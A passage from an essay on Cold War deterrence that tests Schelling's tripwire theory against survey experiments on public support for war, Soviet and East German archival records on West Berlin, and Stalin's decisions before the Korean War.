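The defenders' better argument concerns the first hours of an attack. Soldiers under fire shoot back without waiting for the president. An army invading West Germany would have run into American divisions, and the United States would have been at war before anyone in Washington had decided to fight. The president could then have continued or stopped, but stopping would have meant ordering a quarter of a million men to retreat or surrender in front of the allies they had come to defend.

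In Berlin the fighting would probably have ended much sooner. After a day or two the president would have faced a lost city and several thousand American prisoners, along with the families who lived there with them. Prisoners can anger the public, but they also give a government something to negotiate about. When North Korea seized the American intelligence ship *Pueblo* in 1968, killing one sailor and holding 82 others, the United States bargained for eleven months and signed an apology to get them back.

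### What Americans say they would support

Schelling thought the death of a garrison would make it politically impossible for its government to back out. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which people read randomly assigned versions of an invented crisis. If support for war is higher among people who read one version than among those who read another, the difference between the versions must be the reason.

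In an experiment described on the website Good Authority, Ward and Musgrave (2018) recruited 1,200 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. The scenarios varied in fifteen ways, including the number of American troops in the victim's territory. The table gives the approximate effect, in percentage points, of several features on the chance that a participant would support American intervention.

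| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of American troops in the country | No troops | +3 |
| A few thousand American troops in the country | No troops | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the country | No treaty | +5 |
| Approval by the UN Security Council | No approval | +5 |
| Roughly even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
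| Several thousand American casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 American casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The troops raised support only slightly, and increasing their number from a few thousand to ten times as many made no visible difference. A treaty raised support at least as much, although Snyder had recommended tripwires as stronger than a treaty. The prospect of heavy losses reduced support more than five times as much as the troops raised it, and even those losses were tiny compared with those a war over Berlin might have caused.

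But this experiment does not quite test Schelling's claim because, as Ward and Musgrave point out, the American troops in the scenarios were in danger but had not been attacked. Musgrave and Ward later ran two experiments in which an enemy did attack American troops abroad, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the pattern of answers fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation.

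What a government has to do depends on why it is fighting. A government that fights for its reputation has to defend the ally, or recover what the ally has lost, because other countries are watching whether it keeps its promises. If the public wants revenge, the government might satisfy it by sinking some ships or bombing an airfield, without retaking the lost city. The political scientist Rachel Stein also found that a vengeful public does not simply force a reluctant leader to fight. Leaders who want a war can use the desire for revenge to build support for it, and it seems that those who do not want one can often ignore it.

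Other experiments support Schelling more. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, measured how much domestic approval a leader loses by making a threat and then backing down, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. His participants read that a country had attacked its neighbour and that the American president had threatened to push the invaders out but had not done so. They disapproved of the president more if they had also read that 20 Americans had died in the early fighting. Tomz found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they grew with the level of escalation. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found a similar result in Britain, where participants judged a prime minister's empty threat more harshly after reading about the deaths of four British pilots.

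So twenty deaths make backing down more damaging, but in the worked example the penalty for yielding must exceed 90 to change the leader's decision, and a penalty of 30 is too small. Tomz showed that audience costs exist, but *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) criticizes him for not comparing them with what a leader would lose by going to war. If voters would punish a president more for a disastrous war than for a broken promise, the audience cost will not make him fight. Trager and Vavreck therefore measured approval of the president after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

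There is also strong evidence from the survey experiments in *Coercion and Provocation* that threats and force can make a country more willing to go on, when they ought to make it less willing. The article attributes this to a concern for reputation and honour. That explanation is closer to what Schelling had in mind, and it conflicts somewhat with Musgrave and Ward's finding that revenge explains more than reputation.

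Treaties seem to matter politically despite their legal loopholes. The Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally?* reports a survey that gave people in the United States, Britain, Russia, China, India and Brazil a scenario about an invasion and asked whether their country should send its military to stop it. An alliance with the victim affected their answers, more strongly in the NATO countries than elsewhere. Few respondents can have known that Article 5 lets each member decide how to respond.

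Yet the starting level of support is not overwhelming, even for long-standing allies. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* found that 52 per cent of Americans favoured using troops to defend South Korea against the North, compared with 41 per cent for defending Taiwan. South Korea has an American garrison and a seventy-year-old treaty, while Taiwan has neither. The two cases differ in too many other ways for the 11-point gap to measure the effect of a tripwire. But the South Korean figure does suggest that a president who wanted to stay out of a second Korean war would have found plenty of voters to agree with him.

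All these studies ask people today about imaginary or future wars, whereas Americans in 1961 had lived through the Second World War and Korea. None of the scenarios can reproduce how the public would react in the week after losing a real garrison. Public opinion may also constrain presidents less than the theory assumes. RAND (2004) reviewed American military operations and concluded that the lack of majority support had not stopped presidents from undertaking them. A president might therefore have fought for Berlin against the wishes of most voters, but in that case public pressure would not have been what bound him to fight.

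### When American servicemen did die

In the autumn of 1941 the United States was neutral, but its navy was escorting supply convoys bound for Britain across part of the Atlantic. German submarines attacked several American ships, and in October they hit two destroyers and killed 126 men. No wave of public anger followed, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation for those attacks, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. The United States entered the war only in December, after Japan bombed Pearl Harbor and Germany declared war on it.

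In October 1983 a suicide bomber drove a truck into the barracks of American peacekeepers in Beirut and killed 241 servicemen. President Ronald Reagan first said the force would stay, but he withdrew it within four months. In October 1993 eighteen American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, Somalia. President Bill Clinton sent reinforcements but also announced a withdrawal date, and the troops were out by the following spring. The public did not punish either president for withdrawing.

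Beirut and Mogadishu refute the idea that American deaths automatically produce a wider war, but they otherwise had little in common with an attack on West Berlin or Seoul. The soldiers there were on peacekeeping missions that few Americans cared about, and no treaty required them to be there. Their attackers were militias, with no army to defeat and no conquered territory to give back. Above all, a president could end the danger by withdrawing the troops and accepting some embarrassment. Leaving Berlin would have meant handing over two million people who had trusted American promises, and every other ally would have seen it happen.

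The German attacks on American destroyers in 1941 are a closer parallel. The attacker was a great power, and most Americans knew that fighting back could mean joining a world war. Their caution is some evidence that fear of a terrible war can outweigh anger over the dead. But the submarines took no territory, and the ships had been helping one side, so many Americans could blame their own government's policy. The deaths also did not make the United States retreat. Roosevelt had told the navy in September to shoot at German submarines on sight, and in November he got Congress to let American merchant ships carry arms and sail into the war zone.

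Any argument against the tripwire based on these three cases should also account for Pearl Harbor, where a surprise Japanese attack killed about 2,400 Americans. Congress declared war on Japan the next day with one dissenting vote. A Soviet assault on the Berlin garrison would have resembled Pearl Harbor more than Beirut, since it would have been an open attack by a government on American forces at their base. But Hawaii was American territory, and Japan had no nuclear weapons. Given these differences, it seems that the loss of the garrison would have made some military response very likely, but general war would have remained uncertain.

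### How tightly the United States had bound itself

The commitments left the United States little choice about fighting on the ground in West Germany, because its army would have been in the battle from the start. The same was true, with smaller numbers, in South Korea. In Berlin, the United States had committed itself to a serious reaction of some kind, but the garrison could have fallen before the president decided on one, and Western plans for the city gave him several steps to choose from. The United States had hardly committed itself at all to using nuclear weapons. Even after American soldiers had died in Germany, the president would still have had to order a nuclear strike, which is why the allies never quite stopped doubting that he would.

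The first premise is therefore too strong. American presidents kept ways out of a war in each of these places, some of them deliberately. The commitments made those ways out more damaging to use, and nobody could measure in advance how much more.

That may have been enough to deter, since the attacker in the worked example holds back once the chance of a fight is a little over one in ten. A Soviet planner could have noticed every loophole in Article 5 and still have put the chance of an American war well above that. He could be deterred without believing that the Americans had no choice, as long as he could not rely on them to give in.

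A defender does best if the attacker believes the defender is bound to fight when it is not. Suppose the defender in the example would really fight only one time in twenty. If it is attacked anyway, it loses 14.5 on average, whereas a defender that is truly bound loses 100. Every government therefore has a motive to look more committed than it is. Its adversary knows this and will discount what it sees, as Khrushchev did, or pretended to do, in his talk with Harriman. The discount had a limit because the soldiers were really there and the president himself could not have been certain how he would act after losing them.

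If this is how the commitments worked, their success is weaker evidence for binding oneself than it first appears. The Soviet Union would have been facing a government that had made retreat more damaging for itself but could still choose it. People who cite the Cold War to support irreversible commitments are relying on a case in which nobody made one, at least on the nuclear question.

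## West Berlin: whether there was an attack to deter

The second premise was that an attack would otherwise have been likely. In the 1960s Schelling had to guess what Soviet leaders intended to do about West Berlin. Since the Soviet bloc collapsed, historians have been able to read some of what those leaders and their East German allies told one another in private.

### How far the Soviet Union went

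In June 1948 the Western powers, who were preparing to turn their zones of Germany into a separate state, introduced a new currency there. Stalin wanted them to give up the plan or leave Berlin, and Soviet troops closed the roads, railways and waterways to the western sectors. The Western garrison did not deter the blockade. But Stalin did not attack the garrison or shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city for the next eleven months, and in May 1949 he lifted the blockade without achieving either aim. No firm promise yet backed the garrison. George and Smoke (1974), in *Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, credit the blockade with creating the American commitment to West Berlin.

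Khrushchev began the second crisis in November 1958 by giving the Western powers six months to agree to turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city", which would have meant withdrawing their troops. If they refused, he would give East Germany, which they did not recognise, control of the access routes to the city. He let the deadline lapse in May 1959, while foreign ministers were discussing Germany in Geneva, and talked to Eisenhower about Berlin at Camp David that September. A summit in Paris collapsed in May 1960 after Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane, and Khrushchev decided to wait for the next president.

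George and Smoke think Soviet leaders had found a way to "design around" American deterrence. Planners in Washington had prepared for an assault or another blockade, but the Soviets sent a diplomatic note instead. Its deadline was six months away, and its wording was vague enough for Khrushchev to retreat if the risk began to look too great.

Khrushchev renewed the ultimatum when he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. East Germans were by then leaving in large numbers, about 30,000 in July alone according to *Ulbricht and the Concrete 'Rose'* (Harrison 1993). Most went through Berlin, where they could still cross freely into the western sectors and fly out to West Germany. In his July address, Kennedy named what he considered essential: the presence of Western troops in West Berlin, access to the city, and the freedom of its people to choose their own system. He did not mention movement between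 the two halves of Berlin. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later wrote that Kennedy had left it out to show what the West would and would not fight for.

Steury's *Bitter Measures* opens just after midnight on 13 August, when East German soldiers drove up in trucks and began to unroll barbed wire through the centre of the city. They stayed on their own side of the line, and four days later they began to add concrete blocks. The Wall trapped East Germans and divided families, but it did not affect anything on Kennedy's list.

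American and Soviet tanks did face each other that October, in a dispute over identity papers. East German guards had asked an American diplomat for his papers at the Checkpoint Charlie crossing point, and the Americans denied that East Germany had any right to check them. General Lucius Clay, Kennedy's representative in the city, sent armed escorts and then tanks. Soviet tanks lined up opposite them on 27 October. Kennedy got a private message to Khrushchev, and after about sixteen hours the Soviet tanks pulled back, followed by the American ones.

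Khrushchev had tried to avoid this kind of quarrel. On 28 September he had asked Walter Ulbricht, the East German leader, not to change the border controls again. On 17 October he had told a party congress that a peace treaty with East Germany did not have to be signed that year.

### What the West planned to do about a blocked road

An incident in November 1958 suggests that a Western response would not have been automatic. Soviet soldiers held three American army trucks outside Berlin for eight and a half hours. Norstad, the NATO commander, proposed sending a test convoy and, if the Soviets detained it too, rescuing it with the least force necessary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go ahead at once. Eisenhower had some sympathy for the plan but wanted to consult the allies first, and he suspended all convoys to Berlin in the meantime. George and Smoke remark that he showed no sign of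 worrying about how the Soviets would interpret the suspension.

The following April, the United States, Britain and France set up a secret planning staff called Live Oak. *Military Planning for Berlin Emergency (1961-1968)* (Pedlow, 2011) describes its task as finding responses to a blockade other than a second airlift. West Germany joined in 1961. The staff's plans began with a small probe, in which a few vehicles would drive up the motorway to test whether anyone would stop them. Larger versions would use a battalion or a division.

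NATO drew up further plans in case Live Oak's failed. These included ground and air attacks along the access routes, pressure on Soviet-bloc shipping worldwide, and possibly using a nuclear weapon as a demonstration. NATO's *SHAPE Berlin Contingency Plans* (1962) describe the land and air measures as a "catalogue" to select from. In October 1961 Kennedy approved a sequence for such measures. The allies would begin with probes and protests. If the road stayed closed, they would mobilise and impose an economic embargo, then fight with conventional forces, and only then turn to nuclear weapons, starting with a few selected targets.

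The plans required someone to decide at each stage whether to continue. In draft instructions to its commanders, NATO (1961) left the execution of any plan to "decisions by governments" at the time. NATO (1965) still preferred a sequence of steps because it allowed "maximum flexibility". Under this scheme, the allies could send a probe before declaring a formal alert, but NATO's commander had to ask for authority to declare even the lowest level of alert.

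So if East German guards had closed the motorway, four governments would have argued about whether to send a few trucks, rather than going to war automatically. These plans dealt with a blocked road, though, not an assault in which the garrison would already have been fighting. The planners concentrated on the road because they thought a closure was more likely than an assault. George and Smoke write that officials in Washington felt reasonably confident that the Soviets would not miscalculate so badly as to attack outright.

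The uncontrolled risk that Schelling described could still have deterred a Soviet leader who knew all this, because each step would have brought more armed men from the two sides close together.

### What the Soviet and East German records contain

Poast and Reiter go further than those officials. They conclude from the declassified records that the garrison deterred nothing, because Soviet leaders never intended to attack West Berlin in 1948–49 or 1958–61.

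Harrison's documents on the second Berlin crisis mostly support those who doubt there was an attack to deter. Harrison reports no proposal to invade. Ulbricht and Khrushchev argued for years about refugees, the failing East German economy, Western recognition of East Germany, and who should control the routes to Berlin. They met in Moscow on 30 November 1960 to plan their tactics for the coming year and spent much of the time discussing steel, butter and the danger of a West German trade embargo. Khrushchev declined to hand over 68 tons of gold. In August 1961, Ulbricht gave a 43-page speech to the Warsaw Pact's leaders, asking for a closed border, economic help and, later, a peace treaty.

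Ulbricht hoped to annex West Berlin, whereas Khrushchev mainly wanted to use its vulnerability to make the West accept East Germany. Zubok (1993), in *Khrushchev and the Berlin Crisis (1958-1962)*, describes Khrushchev as willing to settle for a neutral city that traded with both sides, and as having improvised most of his first ultimatum. His foreign minister did not draft the threatened peace treaty until a month later. At about the same time, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington passed word to Vice-President Richard Nixon that there would be no war over Berlin.

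But Soviet officials wanted to change West Berlin's status. In February 1958 two diplomats at the Soviet embassy in East Berlin recommended the "gradual economic and political conquest" of West Berlin. At the November 1960 meeting Khrushchev promised Ulbricht a plan to oust the Western powers gradually, but "without war".

The records also have a large gap. Harrison warned that she had no access to the archives of the Soviet Defence Ministry, the KGB and the top leadership, where one would expect to find any invasion plan. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali later obtained notes of meetings of the Presidium, the party's highest body, for their book *Khrushchev's Cold War*. By their account, Khrushchev told his colleagues in May 1961 that the chance of a peace treaty not leading to war was better than 95 per cent. He was also prepared to shoot down Western aircraft if they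 tried to break a new blockade. He appears more dangerous in this account than in Poast and Reiter's essay, but he was still talking about blockading the city rather than invading it.

East German officers planned in the 1980s to capture West Berlin. After German reunification, researchers found that the East German army had rehearsed an attack on the city, in exercises called Bordkante, and had assigned roughly 30,000 East German and Soviet troops to the operation. The secret police had prepared to run the city afterwards. These plans were for a general war with NATO, in which no army would have left an enemy garrison behind its lines, so they are not evidence that anyone meant to start a war to take the city.

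### Why an absence of plans proves little

Political scientists distinguish between immediate deterrence, which stops a challenge already under way, and general deterrence, which keeps anyone from seriously considering one. If general deterrence works well, nobody drafts an invasion plan or has to argue against one, so the archives can look the same as if nobody had ever wanted to invade. Similarly, a historian who read the diaries of people who had walked past a guarded bank could not tell who was honest and who had been deterred by the guard.

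An example with invented figures shows how little the absence of plans can prove. Suppose a historian thinks it equally likely that Soviet leaders had no wish to take West Berlin by force and that they would have liked to but assumed it would mean war. If they had no wish to, there is a 95 per cent chance that the open files contain no proposal to invade. If they were deterred, the chance is still 70 per cent, because people seldom write down ideas they regard as hopeless. Finding no proposal should then raise the historian's confidence in the first explanation from 50 per cent to about 58 per cent. The finding would be decisive only if deterred leaders were very likely to leave a record of the attack they had ruled out.

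This is the best reply to Poast and Reiter, but defenders of tripwires take a risk by relying on it. If a rejected invasion plan and the absence of any plan both count as successes for the garrison, only an actual invasion could count as evidence against deterrence. Defenders need to identify evidence that would be different if Soviet leaders had not been interested in invading.

### Remarks about war

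Khrushchev did mention using troops at least once. At the November 1960 meeting he told Ulbricht that the Western powers would not remove their forces without an agreement, and added, "But we will not bring in our forces so that they will remove theirs." He then made his promise to oust them without war. He would have had no reason to rule out using troops if he had no interest in getting the Western soldiers out, and his promise suggests that he ruled it out because he expected it to lead to war.

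Other remarks suggest the same. Khrushchev told Ulbricht that the Soviet Union would have to put its missiles on alert when it signed a peace treaty, though he was almost certain that the West would not go to war over the signing. Yuli Kvitsinsky, a young diplomat at the Soviet embassy in East Berlin during the crisis, told Harrison that he and his colleagues had seen the treaty as a last step because it would badly strain relations with the Western powers. Chinese leaders worried that the treaty could start a major war, and according to a Polish diplomat they relaxed only when Moscow assured them that it would be very careful.

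So the fear of war was real, and it restrained Soviet policy. But none of these people said that the deaths of the garrison would turn a crisis into a war. Their remarks could just as easily reflect fear of American nuclear weapons, or of the general danger of a fight between two armies in the middle of Germany. Ulbricht told the Warsaw Pact leaders that he doubted the West would use force over a treaty, since dying for West Berlin was not a popular slogan. He was trying to win them over, so he may have been more worried than he admitted.

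### Pressure that went round the soldiers

How Soviet leaders applied pressure is more informative. The refugees were leaving West Berlin mainly by air, so the obvious way to stop them was to disrupt the flights. By one account, Ulbricht asked to close the air corridors, and Khrushchev refused because it was too risky. He instead allowed a barrier on East German ground, told Ulbricht to begin with barbed wire and watch how the West reacted, and warned him to go "not one millimeter further". The story comes largely from Jan Sejna, a Czech official who later talked to Western intelligence services, and Harrison could not confirm it from the conference records. But it fits Khrushchev's choice of a solution that fell hardest on East Germans and left Western aircraft and convoys alone.

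Ulbricht reported a month later that the enemy had taken fewer countermeasures than expected. He and Khrushchev had evidently been trying to judge how much they could do without a clash. This is fairly good evidence that something deterred them from interfering with Western forces. It is weaker evidence that the garrison did, since shooting down the aircraft would have been just as dangerous if the city they supplied had no soldiers in it.

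### Places without a garrison

If Western troops made the difference, Soviet and East German leaders should have been more aggressive toward places without them. The hamlet of Steinstücken comes close to a test. It belonged to the American sector but lay just outside the rest of West Berlin, surrounded by East German territory, and it had no American soldiers. East German police occupied it in October 1951 but left within days, after American protests. In September 1961 Clay flew in by helicopter and then stationed three military policemen there, and the East Germans did not try to take it again.

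The first half of the story suggests that East German leaders would take an unguarded piece of the city when the risk looked low. But an American protest was enough to make them leave, even without American soldiers there. The protest may have carried more weight because there was a garrison a few miles away.

Something similar had happened to the city's government in September 1948, when communist crowds broke up meetings of the elected city assembly in the Soviet sector. Most of its members moved to the west of the city, where no crowd drove them out. This comparison is less clear-cut, because the Soviet army controlled the eastern sector and could protect the crowds there.

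Evidence from outside Berlin supports Poast and Reiter. The Soviet Union did not invade Austria or Finland during the Cold War, although Finland had no Western garrison or alliance and Austria had none after 1955. But East German doctors and engineers were leaving through West Berlin, so Soviet leaders had more reason to want the city than to want either country.

### What the garrison may have prevented

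The garrison probably did not prevent an invasion. Khrushchev wanted recognition for East Germany and a West Germany without nuclear weapons, and seizing West Berlin would have damaged his chances of getting either. Even if only police had defended the city, he would have had strong reasons to hold back, because Western governments had publicly promised to protect it and the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union.

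The garrison did not stop the Soviet Union from putting pressure on West Berlin. It was in place during the blockade, both ultimatums and the building of the Wall. But it may have made it much harder for that pressure to end in a takeover. If the Western powers had withdrawn their soldiers in 1950 and left only a promise, Ulbricht, who already claimed that all of Berlin lay on East German territory, could have used salami tactics. He could have sent in a few policemen to guard a railway station, then customs officers, then a new police chief. With Western troops in each Western sector, his men would sooner or later have had to arrest or shoot some of them. George and Smoke write that the garrisons were meant to be just large enough to force the Soviets into large-scale and unmistakable military action if they wanted to take the city quickly.

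The troops also gave the Western powers a reason to keep using the roads. A peace treaty would have given East German guards control over the passage of American army convoys, and Khrushchev would have had to choose between letting them through and risking a fight. Without a garrison there would have been no convoys, and the treaty would have been much safer for him to sign.

The garrison may also have had little to do with Khrushchev's decision to drop the separate treaty. Kvitsinsky thought the Wall had solved the problems the treaty was supposed to solve, so Khrushchev may have dropped it because he no longer needed it. His intentions in the earlier round are also unclear. The CIA's *On the Front Lines of the Cold War* leaves open whether Western persistence dissuaded him from pulling Soviet personnel out of East Berlin or the threat was a sham all along.

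Khrushchev's own conduct shows that a public pledge does not always bind the person who makes it. He had told Ulbricht that their prestige would suffer if they did not sign a treaty in 1961, and he repeated the threat to Kennedy in person, but he then let it drop. Chinese officials complained that the West would now take him for a bluffer. He evidently preferred that to risking a confrontation if an East German guard tried to turn back an American convoy.

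## Korea: what changed when American troops left and came back

Korea is the closest thing the Cold War offers to an experiment on the third premise, that the removal of choice was what deterred attack. The last American combat units left in June 1949, and North Korea invaded a year later. After 1953, with American divisions back near the front line, it did not invade again. West Berlin allows no such comparison, because Western soldiers stayed there throughout the Cold War and nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have done without them.

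The evidence about intentions is also better than it is for Berlin. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, needed Soviet weapons and Soviet permission to attack. According to *Stalin's Korean U-Turn* (Kim Donggil, 2011), he asked for permission at least 48 times before 1950. Stalin had to explain his refusals, and some of his explanations survive.

### From refusal to approval

Kim Il Sung went to Moscow in March 1949. At the first meeting, on 5 March, he asked mostly for machinery, credit and teachers. According to the official record, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Notes of the Conversation between Comrade I.V. Stalin and a Governmental Delegation* (1949), Stalin asked how many American troops were in the South. Kim said there were up to 20,000, and that the South Korean army numbered about 60,000. Stalin jokingly asked whether he was afraid of them.

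Two days later Kim proposed an invasion. Weathersby (2002), in *Should We Fear This?*, quotes Stalin's reply from documents in the Russian presidential archive. Stalin told Kim that the northern army was not overwhelmingly superior and that the American troops still in the South would interfere. He added that an attack would break the Soviet-American agreement on the 38th parallel, which made interference even more likely. Stalin had no objection in principle. He said that if the South attacked first, Kim could counterattack and everyone would understand.

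The American withdrawal did not reassure Stalin at first. In April he told Terenty Shtykov, his ambassador in Pyongyang, that the Americans were leaving to free the South Korean army for an attack in June. He closed a Soviet naval base in North Korea and ordered Kim not to provoke anyone. He had misread the Americans. Washington had postponed the withdrawal four times because it feared that the South would collapse, and the general in charge of the American advisers was telling the South Koreans that they would lose both the advisers and their economic aid if they invaded the North. But Stalin had correctly seen that a garrison can restrain the ally it protects as well as that ally's enemy.

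No southern attack came, and Kim tried again. According to Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, Kim argued in August that the 38th parallel had lost its meaning now that the Americans had gone. In early September he asked to seize the Ongjin peninsula, southern territory on the west coast. Gromyko (1949), in *Telegram from Gromyko to Tunkin at the Soviet Embassy in Pyongyang*, sent the embassy a list of Moscow's questions, including whether any American troops remained and what the Americans might do.

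Grigory Tunkin, who was running the embassy, put these questions to the North Koreans. Tunkin (1949), in *Telegram from Tunkin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, reported 500 American military advisers according to official figures, and a total of 2,400 according to unconfirmed intelligence (900 advisers and 1,500 soldiers and security officers). He advised against even the limited attack because he thought it would probably grow into a full war that the North could not win quickly, and that the Americans, after their failure in China, would intervene more decisively in Korea than they had there.

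The Politburo agreed. It instructed Shtykov to tell Kim that his army was not strong enough and that he had done too little to prepare an uprising in the South (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Politburo Decision to Confirm the Following Directive to the Soviet Ambassador*, 1949). It added that a long war could give the Americans an excuse to interfere. In an earlier draft that Weathersby quotes, two Soviet ministers wrote more bluntly that the Americans would "certainly move their troops into South Korea".

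At a lunch on 17 January 1950, Kim, drunk, complained to Shtykov that he could not sleep because he was thinking about unification. Stalin replied on 30 January that he was ready to help. When Kim came to Moscow in April, Stalin approved the invasion on condition that the Chinese leader, Mao Zedong, also agreed, which Mao did in May. The plan was to begin with a local fight on the Ongjin peninsula to obscure who had started the war. On 21 June, after hearing that the South had learned of the plan, Stalin accepted Kim's proposal to attack along the whole front instead, and the invasion began four days later.

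| Date | American forces in the South | Stalin's decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 1949 | Up to 20,000 | Refuses an invasion |
| September 1949 | Between 500 and 2,400 | Refuses even a limited attack |
| April 1950 | About 500 advisers | Approves an invasion |

The American garrison was apparently not the only thing holding Stalin back, since he refused in September, after the troops had left, and approved the invasion only about seven months later. Scholars have explained the change in three main ways.

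### The chance of a quick victory

Poast and Reiter argue that the important change was in the local balance of forces. In 1949 a large American contingent made a quick northern conquest unlikely, but by the spring of 1950 only a tripwire remained. Stalin then became confident that the North could overrun the South before American reinforcements arrived.

Much of what he said in April fits this. He wanted a war that was "quick and speedy", so that the southerners and Americans would have no time to come to their senses. Kim promised to win in three days, and expected the conquest itself to discourage the Americans, who would arrive to find all of Korea supporting the new government. A fait accompli tempts an attacker partly because the defender must then consider retaking a country, which is usually harder than holding one.

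The North Korean plan nearly worked. Seoul fell on the third day, and by August the North Koreans had pushed the defenders back to a small area around the port of Pusan. American troops reached Korea in time only because they were already occupying Japan.

The balance had also shifted because the northern army had grown, which may have mattered more than the American departure. In September 1949, by Tunkin's figures, the North had 97,500 men and 64 tanks. Stalin then agreed to arm three more divisions, and Korean veterans of the Chinese civil war came home to join them. About 3,000 Russians worked on the build-up before the war, according to the American army's official history, as reproduced at Korean War Online. By June 1950 the North had roughly 135,000 men and 150 tanks, while the South had fewer than 100,000 men and no tanks. American troops could have offset some of this if they had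 stayed. Still, the growth of the northern army explains why Stalin could refuse an invasion in September 1949 and approve one in April 1950, when American troop numbers had hardly changed in between.

Stationing twenty thousand soldiers in a country makes an invasion harder and makes it nearly certain that their government will enter the war immediately. When Stalin said in March 1949 that the Americans would "interfere", he might have been worried about either effect. The American withdrawal removed both obstacles together, so comparing 1949 with 1950 cannot show which one mattered to him. The comparison does suggest, as almost everyone would agree, that a substantial force deters better than a few hundred advisers.

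The advisers are in any case a poor test of tripwires. If Schelling's garrison in Berlin worked, it was because a president had publicly staked his country's reputation on it. The men in Korea were there to train an army, and Washington had spent two years trying to get its troops out. Poast and Reiter also point out that early reports of American casualties did not make Stalin pull back, and that he pressed the North Koreans to hurry. He did press them in a telegram of 1 July, but in the text that Weathersby prints he asks about American air raids on the North, not American deaths. He sent it a day after President Harry Truman had announced that ground troops were on their way. The war had already begun by then, so the tripwire could no longer have deterred him from starting it.

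### Doubts about the American commitment

Many historians have blamed the North Korean invasion on a speech Dean Acheson gave to the National Press Club in Washington on 12 January 1950. Acheson said the American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines, which left South Korea outside it. He said nobody could guarantee the other areas against attack, and their people would have to rely first on themselves and then on the United Nations. Stalin sent his encouraging reply to Kim less than three weeks later, and Republican politicians were soon accusing Acheson of having given the North a green light.

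Matray makes a good case that the speech had little effect. Among the Soviet documents released by the time he wrote, he found only one in which communist leaders discussed it, the record of a meeting in Moscow on 17 January. Mao, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Vyshinsky and his predecessor Vyacheslav Molotov talked about Acheson's remarks on China but not about Korea, and Mao wondered whether the speech was a smokescreen for an American occupation of Taiwan. Kim Il Sung did not mention the speech to Shtykov at lunch that day. The North Koreans seem to have thought that Acheson had put the South inside the perimeter, because a newspaper had misreported the speech. The line was also not new, since General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander in Japan, had drawn the same one in public ten months earlier.

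But Stalin could have doubted the American commitment without Acheson's help. Acheson later said that the Russians would have learned more from the two years of agitation to bring the troops home and from Congress's defeat of a minor Korean aid bill. In April 1950 Stalin told Kim that, according to information from the United States, "the prevailing mood is not to interfere". Weathersby suspects, from the timing, that he had learned of NSC-48, a secret policy paper of December 1949 that left the Asian mainland outside the defence line. She thinks the spy was probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean. That is doubtful, since Maclean had been moved from Washington to Cairo in 1948, but Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, was in Washington by December 1949.

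Stalin was never sure that the Americans would stay out. In April, after listing the favourable signs, he asked again whether they would interfere. A few days before the invasion, he let the North Koreans use Soviet ships for landings but would not allow Soviet sailors aboard, in case their presence gave Washington a pretext to intervene. In the terms of the worked example, he seems to have put the chance of an American war well above zero and gone ahead anyway.

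### China, the bomb and who would pay for a war

Stalin told Kim what he thought had changed. The communists had won in China, which now had troops to spare for Korea, and the Americans had not fought to stop them from winning. China had also signed an alliance with the Soviet Union, which would make Washington more hesitant, and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Stalin did not list the American withdrawal from Korea, although he may have thought it too obvious to mention.

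Kim Donggil objects that the dates do not fit. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949, and Mao proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October. Yet Stalin refused Kim Il Sung in September, rebuked Shtykov at the end of October for letting northern troops attack across the border, and told Mao in December that he agreed on the need for years of peace. The bomb and the proclamation cannot have been enough by themselves. The objection does not apply to the Chinese alliance, because Stalin agreed to negotiate it only in January 1950.

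The alliance mattered because it gave Stalin someone else to do the fighting. He told Kim that the Soviet Union would not send troops even if the Americans did, and that help would have to come from Mao. In the worked example, an attacker gains 10 if the defender yields and loses 90 in a war, so a one-in-ten chance of war is enough to deter it. If an ally will bear most of the loss and the attacker would lose only 20, it will attack unless it thinks the chance of war is at least one in three. Deterrence can therefore fail even if the defender's promise is as believable as before, and a garrison would not have changed who bore the losses.

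Kim Donggil goes further and argues that Stalin wanted the Americans to fight. In the treaty talks Stalin had agreed to give up valuable Soviet privileges in China, including a railway and a naval base, and he distrusted Mao. A war between China and the United States would keep the Chinese dependent on him and the Americans away from Europe. The main evidence is Stalin's August 1950 letter to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, published with two commentaries in the Wilson Center's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?* In the letter, Stalin claimed that he had boycotted the UN Security Council to give the Americans "a free hand", and that their entanglement in Korea had improved the balance of power.

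If this is right, an American garrison meant as a tripwire would have made the invasion more attractive to Stalin, since it would have guaranteed the war he was hoping for. But William Stueck, in the other commentary, reads the letter as an attempt to reassure a nervous ally after the fact, which seems more likely. If Stalin had wanted the Americans to intervene, he would not have insisted on winning before they could arrive. Weathersby found that he became extremely nervous when they did come. In October, with the northern army collapsing and the Chinese hesitating, he told Kim to evacuate the country, then changed his mind when Mao sent troops after all.

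### A war the United States had not promised to fight

On 27 June 1950, two days after the invasion, Truman ordered American aircraft and ships to support the South. He committed ground troops on 30 June, and they were in battle by 5 July. No treaty required him to intervene, and the United States had no garrison there to avenge. By Truman's account, he feared that if South Korea fell, communists elsewhere would be emboldened to attack other free countries. Weathersby thinks Stalin failed to see how strongly a massed invasion across a border would remind Western leaders of the Second World War.

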